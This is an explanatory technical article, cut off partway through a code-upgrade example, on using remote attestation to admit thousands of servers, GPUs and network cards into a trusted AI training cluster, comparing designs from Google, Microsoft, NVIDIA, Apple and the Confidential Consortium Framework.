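# Attesting thousands of nodes, switches and network cards as one trusted training cluster

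## How attestation works, and what a cluster adds

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what hardware it is and what firmware and software it started. The computer sends a signed report about itself, and the distant party checks the report before handing over anything valuable. In machine learning, this is often a decryption key. The owner of a model keeps its weights (the numbers that training produces) encrypted on disk, and a machine receives the key only after its report passes. Engineers call this last step key release.

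A large training run needs the same proof from thousands of machines. Each server contains processors, accelerators and network cards, often from different makers and each running its own firmware. The job lasts for weeks, and parts fail along the way. A replacement that joins in week three receives the same keys as the original machines.

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, published as RFC 9334 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. It defines roles and messages and leaves the protocols to others. The attester is the machine that must prove it can be trusted, and its signed report is the evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence against a policy and issues a signed attestation result. The relying party decides what to do with that result; in a training cluster this is usually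 the server that holds the keys. The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the attester's signing hardware is genuine and measures correctly. The manufacturer usually also supplies the reference values, the published measurements that the verifier compares with the evidence. One server can fill several of these roles. The relying party treats the attester as non-compliant until an authentic, favorable result arrives.

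### One attestation, step by step

The chain starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns a random secret into the chip's fuses. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out a common way to turn that secret into an identity, known as DICE. At each reset a small engine in the chip, which alone can read the secret, hashes the code that will run next. (A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file; changing one bit of the file gives an entirely different hash.) The engine then mixes this hash with the secret through a one-way function:

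$$\mathrm{CDI} = H(\mathrm{UDS} \,\|\, H(\mathrm{FMC}))$$

Here UDS is the unique device secret, FMC is the first measured code, $H$ is the hash function, the double bar joins two values end to end, and the result, CDI, is the compound device identifier. A variant, $\mathrm{HMAC}(\mathrm{UDS}, H(\mathrm{FMC}))$, protects the secret better by using it as the key of a message authentication code. After computing the CDI, the engine blocks access to the secret, erases any trace of it from memory, and passes only the CDI to the FMC.

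If malware replaces that code, the hash changes, so the CDI changes too, and the malware cannot compute the old one. A legitimate security patch also changes the CDI, so the manufacturer has to handle a device whose identity has changed. The Android Open Source Project's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes an Android version that extends the scheme by creating a separate cryptographic identity for each piece of firmware that loads. The hash does not cover the engine itself. Some manufacturers can update the engine, and the CDI normally stays the same when they do, so customers have to trust that the update path is protected, without a measurement to check.

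Measured boot comes next. Each stage of startup hashes the following stage before running it. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel. Each such hash is a measurement. The machine keeps its later measurements in registers that software cannot overwrite, only extend, by a rule that Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* writes as:

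$$MR_{new} = hash(MR_{old} \,\|\, hash(measured\ data))$$

The final value depends on every item and the order they loaded in. It also changes with every update, so a policy that names exact register values needs constant upkeep, and Google Cloud advises customers to pick the registers that change least. A log on the machine lists what went into each register. The verifier replays the log through a simulated register, and if the result matches the real register's value, it has good reason to rely on the log and check the entries one by one.

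The verifier now sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number. The root of trust, the small piece of hardware that holds the device's identity key, puts the nonce and the register values into one report and signs it. An attacker who recorded an earlier report cannot reuse it, because it contains a different nonce.

To check the signature, the verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to a manufacturer's root certificate that it already stores. On AMD's processors, a key in the chip signs the report directly. Intel's design adds a link, in which a key derived from secrets in the processor's fuses certifies a separate attestation key that signs the report. The verifier must also check whether the manufacturer has revoked any certificate in the chain. NVIDIA runs online services for its own hardware that answer revocation queries and publish reference values, and another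 that appraises the evidence for customers.

After checking the signature, the verifier compares the measurements with the reference values. A policy can require strict equality, or it can accept any value from a set or any firmware version above a minimum. A match may still not be enough. Birkholz and colleagues mention a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of a given make. A cluster operator has the same problem, since a genuine processor with approved firmware may belong to somebody else.

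If every check passes, the verifier signs its result and the relying party releases the key. The relying party commonly encrypts its reply using a public key that the attester created inside its protected environment and included in the evidence, so only that environment can decrypt it. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) also checks the machine learning program. Its key service first checks the virtual machine and its graphics processors (GPUs). A kernel module then hashes the program, and the service sends the decryption keys only if the hash also satisfies the owner's policy.

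A favorable verdict shows which code the machine started, but that code may still have flaws. A kernel with an exploitable bug produces the same hash on every boot, so the hash matches the reference value and the machine passes. A verifier can reject versions with known bugs, but it has nothing to compare against for unknown ones. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they describe attested systems as being in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

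### Two routes for the verdict

RFC 9334 describes two patterns for passing these messages. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to a verifier, gets a signed result back, and shows that result to the relying party. In the background-check model, the attester gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and waits for the result.

The choice between a passport and a background check matters more as the number of machines grows. A node with a passport can show the same result to several relying parties, such as the network, the data store and the key server, so the verifier does its work only once. But the result can become outdated while the node holds it, and the node and relying party must have agreed on a verifier beforehand. A background check lets the relying party choose the verifier and can give it a result produced for that request, but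 every request requires a call to the verifier. One device can use both, with a passport for network access and a background check for confidential data. In either model, the job depends on the verifier being available. Under the passport model, Birkholz and colleagues count an unreachable verifier as one way the process can fail, along with evidence or results that violate a policy.

### Confidential virtual machines and SPDM

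Whoever controls a server can read a key stored in its ordinary memory. Designs for key release therefore usually send the key to a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host's software never holds. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this encryption keeps the host out and how attestation lets a remote party confirm what is running inside the virtual machine before trusting it.

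Products differ in how much of the evidence comes from hardware. In Intel's version, TDX, a module from Intel measures the virtual firmware and stores every later measurement. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, as Google Cloud offers it, AMD's security processor records only the initial launch. Measurements of the bootloader and kernel go into a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip found in many computers. Google's hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a host, manages the virtual TPM, so the bootloader and kernel measurements give less assurance to a customer who worries about Google's staff.

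The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* points out that machine learning workloads pass their data to accelerators, so protection has to extend beyond the central processor. DMTF, an industry association for systems management, defines the standard for this in its *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025). SPDM lets one component inside a server, such as the central processor, check another, such as a network card. The two agree on cryptographic algorithms. The device being checked proves its identity with a signature whose certificate chain leads to its manufacturer, returns measurements of its firmware and configuration, and sets up session keys for an encrypted channel. A device may also use its permanent key to certify further keys that depend on the hash of its current firmware, an approach similar to DICE. The specification covers how to obtain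 measurements but leaves users to decide which ones to accept. In March 2026 DMTF (2026) announced that SPDM had become an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706.

NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs use SPDM to agree with the processor on a key for the traffic between them. Each GPU also has its own identity key and signs its own reports, so even a server with one GPU produces at least two separate pieces of evidence.

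### A training cluster in outline

In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe an AI data center as related to the scientific supercomputer. Its computing zone consists of nodes, which are servers that each run their own operating system and usually carry several accelerators. Fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink connect accelerators within a server or a rack. A second, InfiniBand-type network connects nodes in different racks. Storage for the training data is a separate zone. The supercomputer design also has a management zone, from which administrators configure the nodes and schedule jobs, so this zone is important when considering insider threats.

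Large models typically train synchronously. Each worker, in the simplest case one accelerator with a full copy of the model, processes its own slice of the data and computes gradients, which are numbers for how each weight should change to reduce the error. An operation called all-reduce adds up the gradients of all workers and returns the total to each of them. All workers then apply the same update before starting the next step. Because every worker needs the total, the slowest one limits the speed of the whole job, and a missing one stops it until the software restarts without that worker or finds a substitute. Whatever one worker contributes also ends up in every copy of the model.

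### The threat model

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* names states and sophisticated insiders as the adversaries of such a facility. They might steal weights and training data, or sabotage or poison a training run.

Insiders at the operator are hard to shut out because they already have working credentials. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) covers both theft of the weights and manipulation of the training of later models, for example through corrupted training code or poisoned synthetic data. Public information about sabotage is limited. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites a press account of an intern who allegedly disrupted a company's model training by altering code, but notes that little is known about the incident. Confidential virtual machines do not stop every insider.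 Many clusters run on Kubernetes, software that places workloads on servers, and Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a running confidential virtual machine with an ordinary management command. Encryption does not prevent this because the session runs inside the virtual machine. *ENCLAVEX* therefore gives keys to the attested program rather than to the whole virtual machine, and disables memory dumps in the kernel.

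An intruder with host control has taken over the hypervisor or operating system of one or more servers, probably to get at the weights and data. The intruder can read unencrypted memory, alter or replay network traffic, and forward attestation requests to another machine. Memory encryption and attestation work best against this kind of attacker.

Someone with physical access can also attach probes to the hardware, and designs differ in whether they aim to resist this. Schambach and colleagues include memory probing among the attacks their system should withstand. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a scheme in which an organization vouches for its own machines, does not defend against attackers who can touch those machines and relies instead on the organization's physical security and purchasing. But an attacker can also probe a machine outside the cluster. *TEE Anchor* is meant to counter attackers who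 have their own machine of the right type and can obtain genuine evidence from it. Birkholz and colleagues note that owners often want to run their own endorser for this reason, one that vouches only for devices they possess.

Most of the concern is about the weights. RAND, an American research institute, describes them as the crown jewels of an AI organization because whoever has them can use the model almost without restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it cites research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The case for strong protection therefore rests more on attackers' motives and abilities than on known thefts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* aims for cyber, physical, insider and supply-chain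 security that holds against the most capable states, though attestation could supply only part of that security.

Ordinary attestation does not detect model swaps, which *AI Integrity* (2026) discusses. In a model swap, the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real weights with its weights. A node that passes attestation will still load a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) unless something also checks the file. *AI Integrity* favors signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage of development. Attestation also does not keep machines running. Schambach and colleagues exclude denial of service from their threat model because anyone who controls the infrastructure can do it trivially. In synchronous training, switching off one node at the right moment halts all the others.

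### From one machine to thousands

A single server already has many roots of trust, with one in the processor, one in each accelerator and more in the network cards. RFC 9334 calls such a server a composite device and uses a large router as its example. Each slot in the router produces its own evidence, and a lead attester collects it, adds a statement about the router's overall layout, and sends everything to the verifier. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential computing on Kubernetes, applies this approach to AI servers by including the GPU's evidence in a combined report for the node. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also divides the verification, so that several verifiers coordinate to judge one complex system.

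Collecting reports into a bundle does not prove that they belong together. Proving that they do is called binding, and without it the verifier is open to a relay attack. The attacker holds a compromised machine, forwards the verifier's question to an honest one, and presents the honest machine's answer as the compromised machine's own. Checking the signatures and the nonce does not expose the relay, because every signature is genuine and the nonce is fresh. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which tries to establish which data center a confidential virtual machine runs in, treats this as the primary threat. A crude relay can often be detected because the distant machine's measurements differ from the local machine's. Comparing measurements probably catches fewer relays in a training cluster, where thousands of nodes start identical software and should report identical values.

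*PRA-TLS* (2026) instead uses a secret key that two protected programs can both derive only if they run on the same machine. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce with this key before the nonce goes into the evidence, and the other tries to decrypt it. Decryption fails if the request has gone to another machine. This method binds programs that share a processor. Accelerators and network cards don't share such a key with their host by default, so they must be bound to it in another way.

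The verdict also has to be correct for every member of the cluster. Any node with a cluster key, a secret reserved for admitted members, can read whatever that key protects, so one wrongly admitted node exposes that material even if every other node handled it correctly. Wrong rejections are also a problem, because a check that rarely fails on one machine will fail somewhere among thousands.

Membership changes as nodes break and spares replace them, and the verifier has to know how old each member's evidence is. It can send every node its own nonce, but it must then remember each one. RFC 9334 describes signed timestamps, which need a trustworthy clock inside the attester, and epoch identifiers. With epoch identifiers, a central distributor periodically broadcasts a new value, and every node includes the latest value in its evidence. This suits a large cluster because the verifier's bookkeeping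 no longer grows with the number of nodes, but it makes the distributor a target. An attacker who can tamper with the broadcasts can in effect freeze time. An attacker who can only delay them can get old evidence accepted as fresh after the node that produced it has been compromised. Birkholz and colleagues warn that this attacker may be a compromised member of the group.

Fresh evidence can still describe an old state. A nonce proves when the root of trust signed the report, while the measurements inside usually date from boot. RFC 9334 gives a test that accounts for the gap:

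$$(t_{result} - t_{nonce}) + (t_{signed} - t_{measured}) < threshold$$

The first bracket is the time between the verifier's challenge and its verdict, measured by the verifier's clock. The second is the age of the measurement when the attester signed it, measured by the attester's clock, and the verifier has to trust the attester to report that age correctly. Suppose a node booted 21 days ago and answers a nonce within two seconds. Its evidence is two seconds old if the test uses only the first bracket, but 21 days old under the full test. If an intruder exploited a kernel bug on day four, the boot measurements on day 21 would still match those from day one, and the node would pass any verifier that checks only the nonce.

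Rebooting the node would produce new measurements, but in synchronous training the other workers must either wait for it to restart or continue without it. Measuring programs while the system runs, as the kernel module in *ENCLAVEX* does, narrows the gap for the training program. But the module is part of the kernel, so an intruder who controls the kernel can interfere with it.

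## Google's data centers: checking each machine before it gets work

Google attests the machines in its own data centers before giving them work. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes the system as of May 2024. A disaggregated machine here means one with several roots of trust, each covering part of the hardware.

In a conference talk, Jeff Andersen, a Google engineer who worked on the company's Titan root-of-trust chip, listed the constraints behind the design. The fleet is large, its machines keep getting more complex, and checking them must not make the data centers less reliable. A main goal was to recover from firmware vulnerabilities across a fleet that large.

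For recovery, Google uses the DICE pattern, in which the key that signs a chip's reports, called the alias key, depends on the chip's current firmware. If Google patches a flaw in the firmware of a root of trust, the patched chip gets a new alias key, and the certificate for that key records the new firmware. An intruder who exploited the flaw may still have the old alias key, but a verifier that requires the new firmware will reject anything signed with that key.

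### A policy for each machine

The service that assigns jobs to machines, called the job scheduler, can do the checking itself, which makes it both verifier and relying party. It asks every root of trust in a machine for signed measurements and compares them with a policy that Google wrote for that one machine. The policy is a signed file with these contents:

| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Root certificate, for each root of trust | Lets the verifier check that the signature leads back to the right manufacturer |
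| Unique hardware identity | Picks out one particular chip, not just a model |
| Expected firmware identity | Shows which firmware the root of trust itself should run |
| Expected measurements for each boot stage | Gives the reference values for the software that the root of trust measures |
| Name and physical location in the machine | Tells the automated repair system which part a result refers to |
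| Revocation serial number, one per policy | Lets Google cancel the policy later |

Google generates a new policy whenever the intended hardware or software changes. When staff assemble or repair a machine, Google creates a model of the roots of trust it should contain. The control plane, the software that manages the fleet, keeps that model current through part swaps and upgrades. It also tracks which software each machine should run and which root of trust should measure that software. It uses these records to generate and sign the policy.

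Because the policy names individual chips, it catches some substitutions that ordinary reference values would miss. A network card from another Google server would have a genuine signature and the right firmware, but the wrong identity. This helps in a training cluster, where all nodes should report the same measurements.

This binding is weaker than it may seem, because it relies on the control plane's records of which chips belong together rather than on proof from the chips themselves. Someone could move a listed card into a different server, forward the verifier's challenges to it, and still get the right answers. Google has to rely on physical security and inventory records to prevent this.

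### Keeping other services out of the check

Google's control plane stores each policy on the machine it describes, and the scheduler fetches the policy from there before checking the machine. Google's schedulers have strict availability targets, and if they relied on a central database for policies, an outage of that database would stop them from assigning work.

An intruder who has compromised the machine can't edit the policy without breaking its signature, but could present an older policy with a valid signature, perhaps one that allows a kernel with a known vulnerability. To prevent this, Google revokes the previous policy when it changes what a machine should run, and verifiers check the policy's revocation serial number against a revocation list.

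To do this, the verifier needs the revocation list and the public keys for checking policy signatures, and it keeps both on its own disk. The keys arrive with the operating system image. Google pushes the list separately in the background, using a system that it already runs for other kinds of credentials and that can send urgent updates during an incident. No outside service has to respond during a check, which should also help when a large job starts and thousands of machines need checking at once.

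The drawback is some delay in revocation. A verifier without the latest list will accept a policy that Google has already canceled, and an attacker who can hold back updates can prolong the delay. Google's choice seems reasonable for a fleet where outages are the more common danger. For a cluster that holds valuable weights, an operator might prefer to refuse machines once the list reaches a certain age, even if some work is lost.

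### An untrusted courier inside the server

The verifier reaches the roots of trust through a baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's main board that administrators use to manage the machine remotely. The controller passes each challenge to the right chip over that chip's internal connection, such as PCIe or USB, and returns the signed replies to the verifier.

Google gives this controller no authority over the result. The verifier itself checks every signed reply against the policy. A hacked controller can make a machine fail the check by dropping or corrupting replies, but it cannot forge a reply that passes.

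Other designs require more trust in the controller. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs, published requirements with contributions from Google and Microsoft engineers. *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (Palmer, Edery and colleagues, 2023) allows a trusted management controller to verify the devices in its server. This reduces network traffic, but an intruder who takes over the controller can then approve a bad device.

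Palmer and colleagues agree with Google that a device can carry evidence without evaluating it. A network card or storage controller may relay messages for the parts attached to it without becoming responsible for their trustworthiness. In RFC 9334's composite device, the lead attester also adds a signed statement about the layout of the whole device, whereas Google gets the layout from the control plane's records.

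### What happens after a pass or a failure

A machine that passes the check receives short-lived credentials for its task. Google requires these credentials for any meaningful action a job takes over the network, so a machine that fails may be switched on and connected but cannot do much. This is similar to key release, except that the machine receives permission to use Google's services instead of a decryption key.

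Google checks machines at defined points, including just before a job starts. That suits short jobs, since Google checks the machine again before the next one. But a training job may occupy the same machine for weeks. The credentials expire sooner, though Google does not say whether a machine must pass a new challenge to renew them.

A machine that fails gets no customer jobs. The repair system receives an alert and automatically tries to reinstall the machine's software. Google says most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, though it gives no figures. If failures rise during a rollout, Google automatically stops the rollout and alerts its reliability engineers. When reinstalling does not fix the affected machines, the engineers return to the previous version or release a corrected one.

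This is sensible if nearly every failure is an accident. It also means that the first response to a failure is a repair, which may destroy evidence. If an intruder has altered a machine's operating system, reinstalling it probably removes the intruder's changes, along with traces an investigator would want. An attacker who tampers with a machine during a bad rollout could also go unnoticed among hundreds of accidental failures.

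The accidents alone are a serious problem for synchronous training. One faulty update could disqualify many nodes at once, and the job cannot continue until it has enough approved machines.

Microsoft handles failures more cautiously. Its *Measured boot and host attestation* describes a Host Attestation Service that runs in a locked-down environment inside each cluster of its Azure cloud. A host that fails attestation loses all communication with the fleet. Staff then investigate the cause and look for signs of a compromise before the host can be repaired and returned to work. This preserves more evidence, but it would be slow if a bad rollout caused thousands of failures.

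The Azure service uses a TPM in each host to check, among other things, that the machine accepts only the right signing keys for boot software and that debugging is off. A host that passes receives credentials that only it can unseal, and only while its TPM registers hold particular values. Copying the credentials to another machine therefore does not help an attacker. Microsoft says that thousands of hosts go through reboots, reinstallations or repairs every day, and that it verifies each host before letting it join the fleet. Its documentation also covers Project Cerberus, Microsoft's hardware root of trust for firmware.

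### NVIDIA's check for other people's fleets

Google and Microsoft built their systems for their own data centers. NVIDIA offers a free service, Fleet Intelligence, to anyone who owns, operates or rents its data-center GPUs. It mostly monitors power, temperature and faults, but it can also attest the GPUs.

A small agent program on each server collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NVIDIA's online verifier, which returns a pass or a fail. According to NVIDIA, these checks run daily or on demand, and the results appear on a dashboard. The agent does not change anything on the server, so the owner has to decide what to do about a GPU that fails. Google's scheduler, by contrast, gives no work to a machine that fails its check.

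One advantage of Fleet Intelligence over an operator's private system is that the manufacturer sets the reference values and runs the verifier, so an operator cannot quietly add a modified firmware version to the accepted list.

However, the service does not cover confidential systems. NVIDIA's *RPM Installation*, part of the agent's documentation, says that attestation needs a GPU of the Blackwell generation or newer and "applies to non-CC mode systems", meaning systems with confidential computing switched off. Older Hopper GPUs can use the monitoring but not the attestation. Every GPU a company rents could therefore pass attestation, showing that its firmware is genuine, while the provider's operating system reads the model weights out of memory.

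### Whom the check protects

Google's machine attestation has the same limit for an outside customer. Google writes and signs the policy, runs the verifier and controls the software that the policy approves. If Google wanted a machine to run a kernel that copies a customer's memory, the control plane could issue a policy that includes that kernel's measurement, and a correctly working verifier would pass the machine.

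The customer would not notice, because they see neither the policy nor the evidence. Even if Google published both, the customer would still need to know what the approved software does and have a way to keep their data from any machine running something else. Google points out that software attestation is only as good as the system that builds the software. If someone corrupts the build, the policy will contain the measurement of the corrupted version.

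Operator-run attestation is still useful for training. A company that trains its own model in its own data center mainly wants to know whether an outsider, a supplier or a mistake has changed its machines, and Google's design addresses that well. The design helps less against insiders who can change the policies or the build system. It offers least to a developer who rents the cluster, or to a government that wants proof of what the cluster runs.

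Confidential virtual machines close part of this gap. Closing the rest depends on who can check the software. Apple and Google let outsiders check some of the software on the two large fleets they run for AI features on phones.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When a request to Apple's AI features needs a larger model than a phone can run, the phone sends it to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple launched in 2024 on servers with its own chips. The phone checks each server's attested measurements against a public log of releases, and encrypts the request so that only servers with a match can read it.

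Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the log as append-only, so Apple cannot remove an entry without detection. Apple promised to publish the software image for every production release so that researchers can study it and check whether it matches the logged measurements. The servers have no remote shell, and only approved kinds of logs and metrics can leave them. Apple noted that few general mechanisms let an outsider match published software to a running server, and named Amazon's Nitro attestation as one specialized exception.

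To run a version of its software that copied users' requests, Apple would have to put that version's measurements in the public log, or phones would not use it. Apple gives itself up to 90 days after the log entry appears to publish the software image. A bad release could therefore handle requests for weeks before researchers could examine it, but Apple could not later deny having run it.

The Trusted Computing Group notes that such a log does not guarantee that anyone inspected the software, but it stops an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher used Apple's virtual test environment to find a flaw in the code that sets up Apple's servers, and received $150,000. A server with that flaw would have passed attestation because the flawed code was part of the published software.

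Outsiders can check less about the hardware. Apple photographs the components at high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a tamper switch, and inspects it again when it reaches the data center. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for the server's keys, and phones will not send data without a valid one. A user can check the certificate but has to trust the people who inspected the machine. Apple also commissioned an independent examination of its controls over this provisioning system. The report, Apple (2026), covers the year to the end of April 2026.

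In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, where it would run on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. This version is more relevant to a training cluster because the company that controls the software no longer owns the data center. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that phones will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple uses confidential virtual machines but also requires that researchers be able to inspect the host's firmware and operating system. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) adds that Apple and Google developed an open-source version of the host software for this purpose.

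Apple made two further changes that a training cluster could borrow. It keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, so an attacker's own GPU would not be listed even if it were genuine. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so subverting one vendor's chip should not be enough to defeat the attestation.

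Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview over the summer of 2026. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, ranked cloud AI systems on a scale from 0 to 3 at an industry summit that June. Systems that an auditor can examine reach level 1, and level 2 requires publicly verifiable software, among other things. On that scale, most of the difference between Apple's service and Google's is the step from level 1 to level 2.

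### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent for its Pixel phones also keeps administrators away from user data, but it establishes trust with the phone differently. The phone's software contains Google's public key. An internal service called Keystore holds the matching private key and decrypts a request only for a server with a valid token. Borg Prime, the system that coordinates all tasks on Google's network, issues the token only after checking the server's attestation.

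Servers further inside the system use tokens from Borg Prime to prove themselves to each other. This is the passport model from RFC 9334. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google compares the evidence with internal reference values. The main processors run confidential virtual machines. Google's own AI chips (TPUs) run on a hardened platform that Google considers comparable.

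Ten consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the system for Google (*Public Report*, 2025). In the detailed results, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that the system gives users a high level of protection from malicious insiders. Google, acting as an organization, could still expose user data, for example by having Borg Prime issue tokens to a modified server that sends copies of the data elsewhere.

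The reviewers consider this unavoidable, since Google designs the TPUs and a chip has to see the data it processes. Cryptographic methods for computing on data the chip cannot read are far too slow for modern AI models. That argument is convincing for the chips, but it does not explain why Borg Prime must be accountable only to Google. Apple also designs its own chips, yet its phones accept server software only after Apple has logged it publicly, although users still depend on Apple for the phone software that performs this check.

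An outsider can verify much less in Google's system. Google publishes a hash of each application's software in a ledger before that software handles requests, and a phone's settings show when the phone has used the service. But Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it gives internal access could verify whether someone had compromised the components. Google said at the time that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. In June 2026, *OpenPcc* (2026) still described the system as hard to verify because it was closed source and Google had made no software available for inspection. Without the software, a published hash shows only that Google committed to a particular version.

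### Why these fleets do not settle the problem for training

Both services run models that are already trained. Google's *Private AI Compute* describes a service that handles tasks such as summarizing recordings, and Apple's service answers requests from Apple devices. Both companies use the small size and short duration of each request in their security designs.

Apple's servers encrypt their data storage with random keys that they discard at every reboot, which erases any data left over from requests. A training job has to save checkpoints and reload them after a failure, so it needs storage that stays readable after a reboot. A phone also encrypts each request for only a few servers, so one compromised server can read only a small share of the traffic. In a training cluster where every worker holds the full model, an attacker who compromises one node can steal the whole model. Splitting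 the model across nodes reduces what each one holds, but sharing one key among all the nodes would undo much of the benefit.

Apple and Google also protect a user's request from the company that runs the model, while a developer who rents a cluster wants to protect the model itself. That developer has to decide which of several thousand machines may hold its keys for weeks at a time. Google's internal servers are closer to what the developer needs, because they attest before communicating with each other. But they all rely on Borg Prime, whereas the developer would need a gatekeeper that the cluster's operator could not control alone.

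## The Confidential Consortium Framework: admitting and removing attested nodes

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is open-source software for running a service on several attested machines without giving any one party control of it. For example, a group of banks could keep shared accounts on a cloud provider's servers without letting the provider read or alter them. CCF specifies who may join a group of attested nodes, who approves each new node, and when that node receives the group's secrets. The designers of a training cluster must decide the same things.

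*Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) separates the operators, who run the nodes, from the consortium members, who govern them. Operators can start and stop machines but are not trusted with the data. The design assumes that the hardware maker is trustworthy, that the framework's own code is correct, and that operators are not trying to shut the service down.

CCF nodes originally ran in Intel's SGX enclaves, regions of memory that the processor reserves for one program. Newer versions run on AMD's SEV-SNP. Version 5.0 is the last long-term release for SGX, and it supports moving a live service from Intel to AMD machines.

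CCF stores every change to the service's data in a ledger, a log that nodes can only add to. One node, the primary, writes new entries and copies them to the others. An entry becomes final once a majority of the nodes hold it together with a later signature that covers it. If the primary fails, the remaining nodes elect another. A service with $n$ nodes can therefore keep working after this many crashes:

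$$f = \left\lfloor \frac{n-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

That is one crash out of three nodes, or two out of five.

### What a newcomer has to prove

A new node first generates a key pair inside its protected memory. According to Microsoft's *Running a CCF Service*, the hash of the public key becomes the node's identifier and is also included in the evidence that the processor signs, along with the measurement of the node's code. Anyone can verify an SGX node with a script that Microsoft supplies. The script checks that the hash in the evidence matches the key the node is using for its encrypted connection, and that the measurement is among the accepted ones.

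Tying the key to the evidence prevents a simple relay attack, because forwarded evidence contains the honest node's public key and the attacker lacks the matching private key. Each node creates a new key pair when it starts, so reusing old evidence fails for the same reason.

The accepted measurements are in a table in the ledger. On Intel hardware, according to Microsoft's *Intel SGX*, the primary compares the new node's measurement with that table. The AMD version checks more values, including, according to Microsoft's *AMD SEV-SNP*, the hash of a policy that describes what the node's software container may do and the measurement of the small virtual machine that launches the container. Since version 6.0, CCF can also require a minimum firmware version for each processor model.

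According to Microsoft's *5.x to 6.0 Migration Guide*, the first node fills the table with its own reference values, so later nodes with the same hardware and software match automatically. The service is therefore trustworthy only if the first node is. IOActive's *Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025), a Microsoft-commissioned review of a three-node CCF service, warns that starting on a compromised machine could allow malicious changes later. It recommends making the first startup repeatable and verifiable.

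IOActive also found a mistake in CCF's code for handling AMD attestation reports. A programmer had copied and pasted a line without changing the variable name, so CCF filled two fields of a report with the wrong data. IOActive rated the flaw as medium risk, and Microsoft fixed it. It was the only finding with a security impact, but it shows that the verifier's code can be wrong even when the evidence is genuine.

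The ledger lists a node that passes the check as pending, and the node receives no secrets while it waits for the consortium members to vote. The vote lets members consider facts that are not in the evidence, such as who owns the machine. The only exception is before the service opens to users, when a node that passes the check joins at once.

All trusted nodes share two cluster keys. The service's private key lets users verify that they have reached the real service, and the ledger key encrypts private data in the ledger. Microsoft's *Node-to-Node Channels* confirms that the primary sends the service's private key to a new node only after the consortium trusts that node. Each node also has its own private key, which it never shares.

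### One join, step by step

Howard and colleagues tested a replacement on a service with three nodes, n0, n1 and n2, and three consortium members, m0, m1 and m2. A script carried out the operator's and members' actions. The numbers below are positions in the ledger.

1. The experimenters kill n0, the primary. Writes stop, while n1 continues to answer read requests. The two remaining nodes elect n2 as primary and writes resume, but the service can't survive another crash.
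2. The script prepares a fourth node, n3, with a recent snapshot of the service's data. The new node sends n2 a join request containing its evidence.
3. n2 accepts the evidence and lists n3 as pending, at entry 198,408.
4. At entry 207,341, m0 proposes trusting n3 and removing n0 in one change.
5. m0 votes for the proposal at entry 208,098. The vote from m1 gives it a majority at entry 209,096, which also marks n3 as trusted and n0 as retiring.
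6. The change needs a majority of the old group (n0, n1, n2) and a majority of the new one (n1, n2, n3). The two surviving nodes, n1 and n2, are enough for both.
7. n3 has been asking at intervals whether it may join. The reply now includes the service's private key and the ledger key, and n3 begins to copy the entries it lacks.
8. At entry 210,844, the primary marks n0 as retired. The service can again survive one crash.

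CCF uses two entries to retire a node because every future primary must know that the node has left before the operator shuts it down. Almost 10,700 entries separate n3's arrival from its admission, and most of them were presumably ordinary writes from the test's users. The service kept working during that time. Because a script cast the votes, the experiment doesn't measure how long human members would take.

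If n0 later restarted, it could not resume its old place, because the host controls its disk and might have restored an old copy of the ledger. CCF makes a crashed node join again with a new key and new evidence. A training cluster could use the same rule for every restarted server.

### One code upgrade, step by step

Upgrading a service's code means replacing its nodes. Microsoft's *Code Upgrade* illustrates the procedure with a service of three nodes, numbered 0 to 2, in which Node 1 is the primary.

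1. The members vote to add the new code's measurement to the table. The service still has three nodes and can survive one crash.
2. The operators start Nodes 3, 4 and 5 with the new code, and the members vote them in. The service now has six nodes and can survive two crashes.
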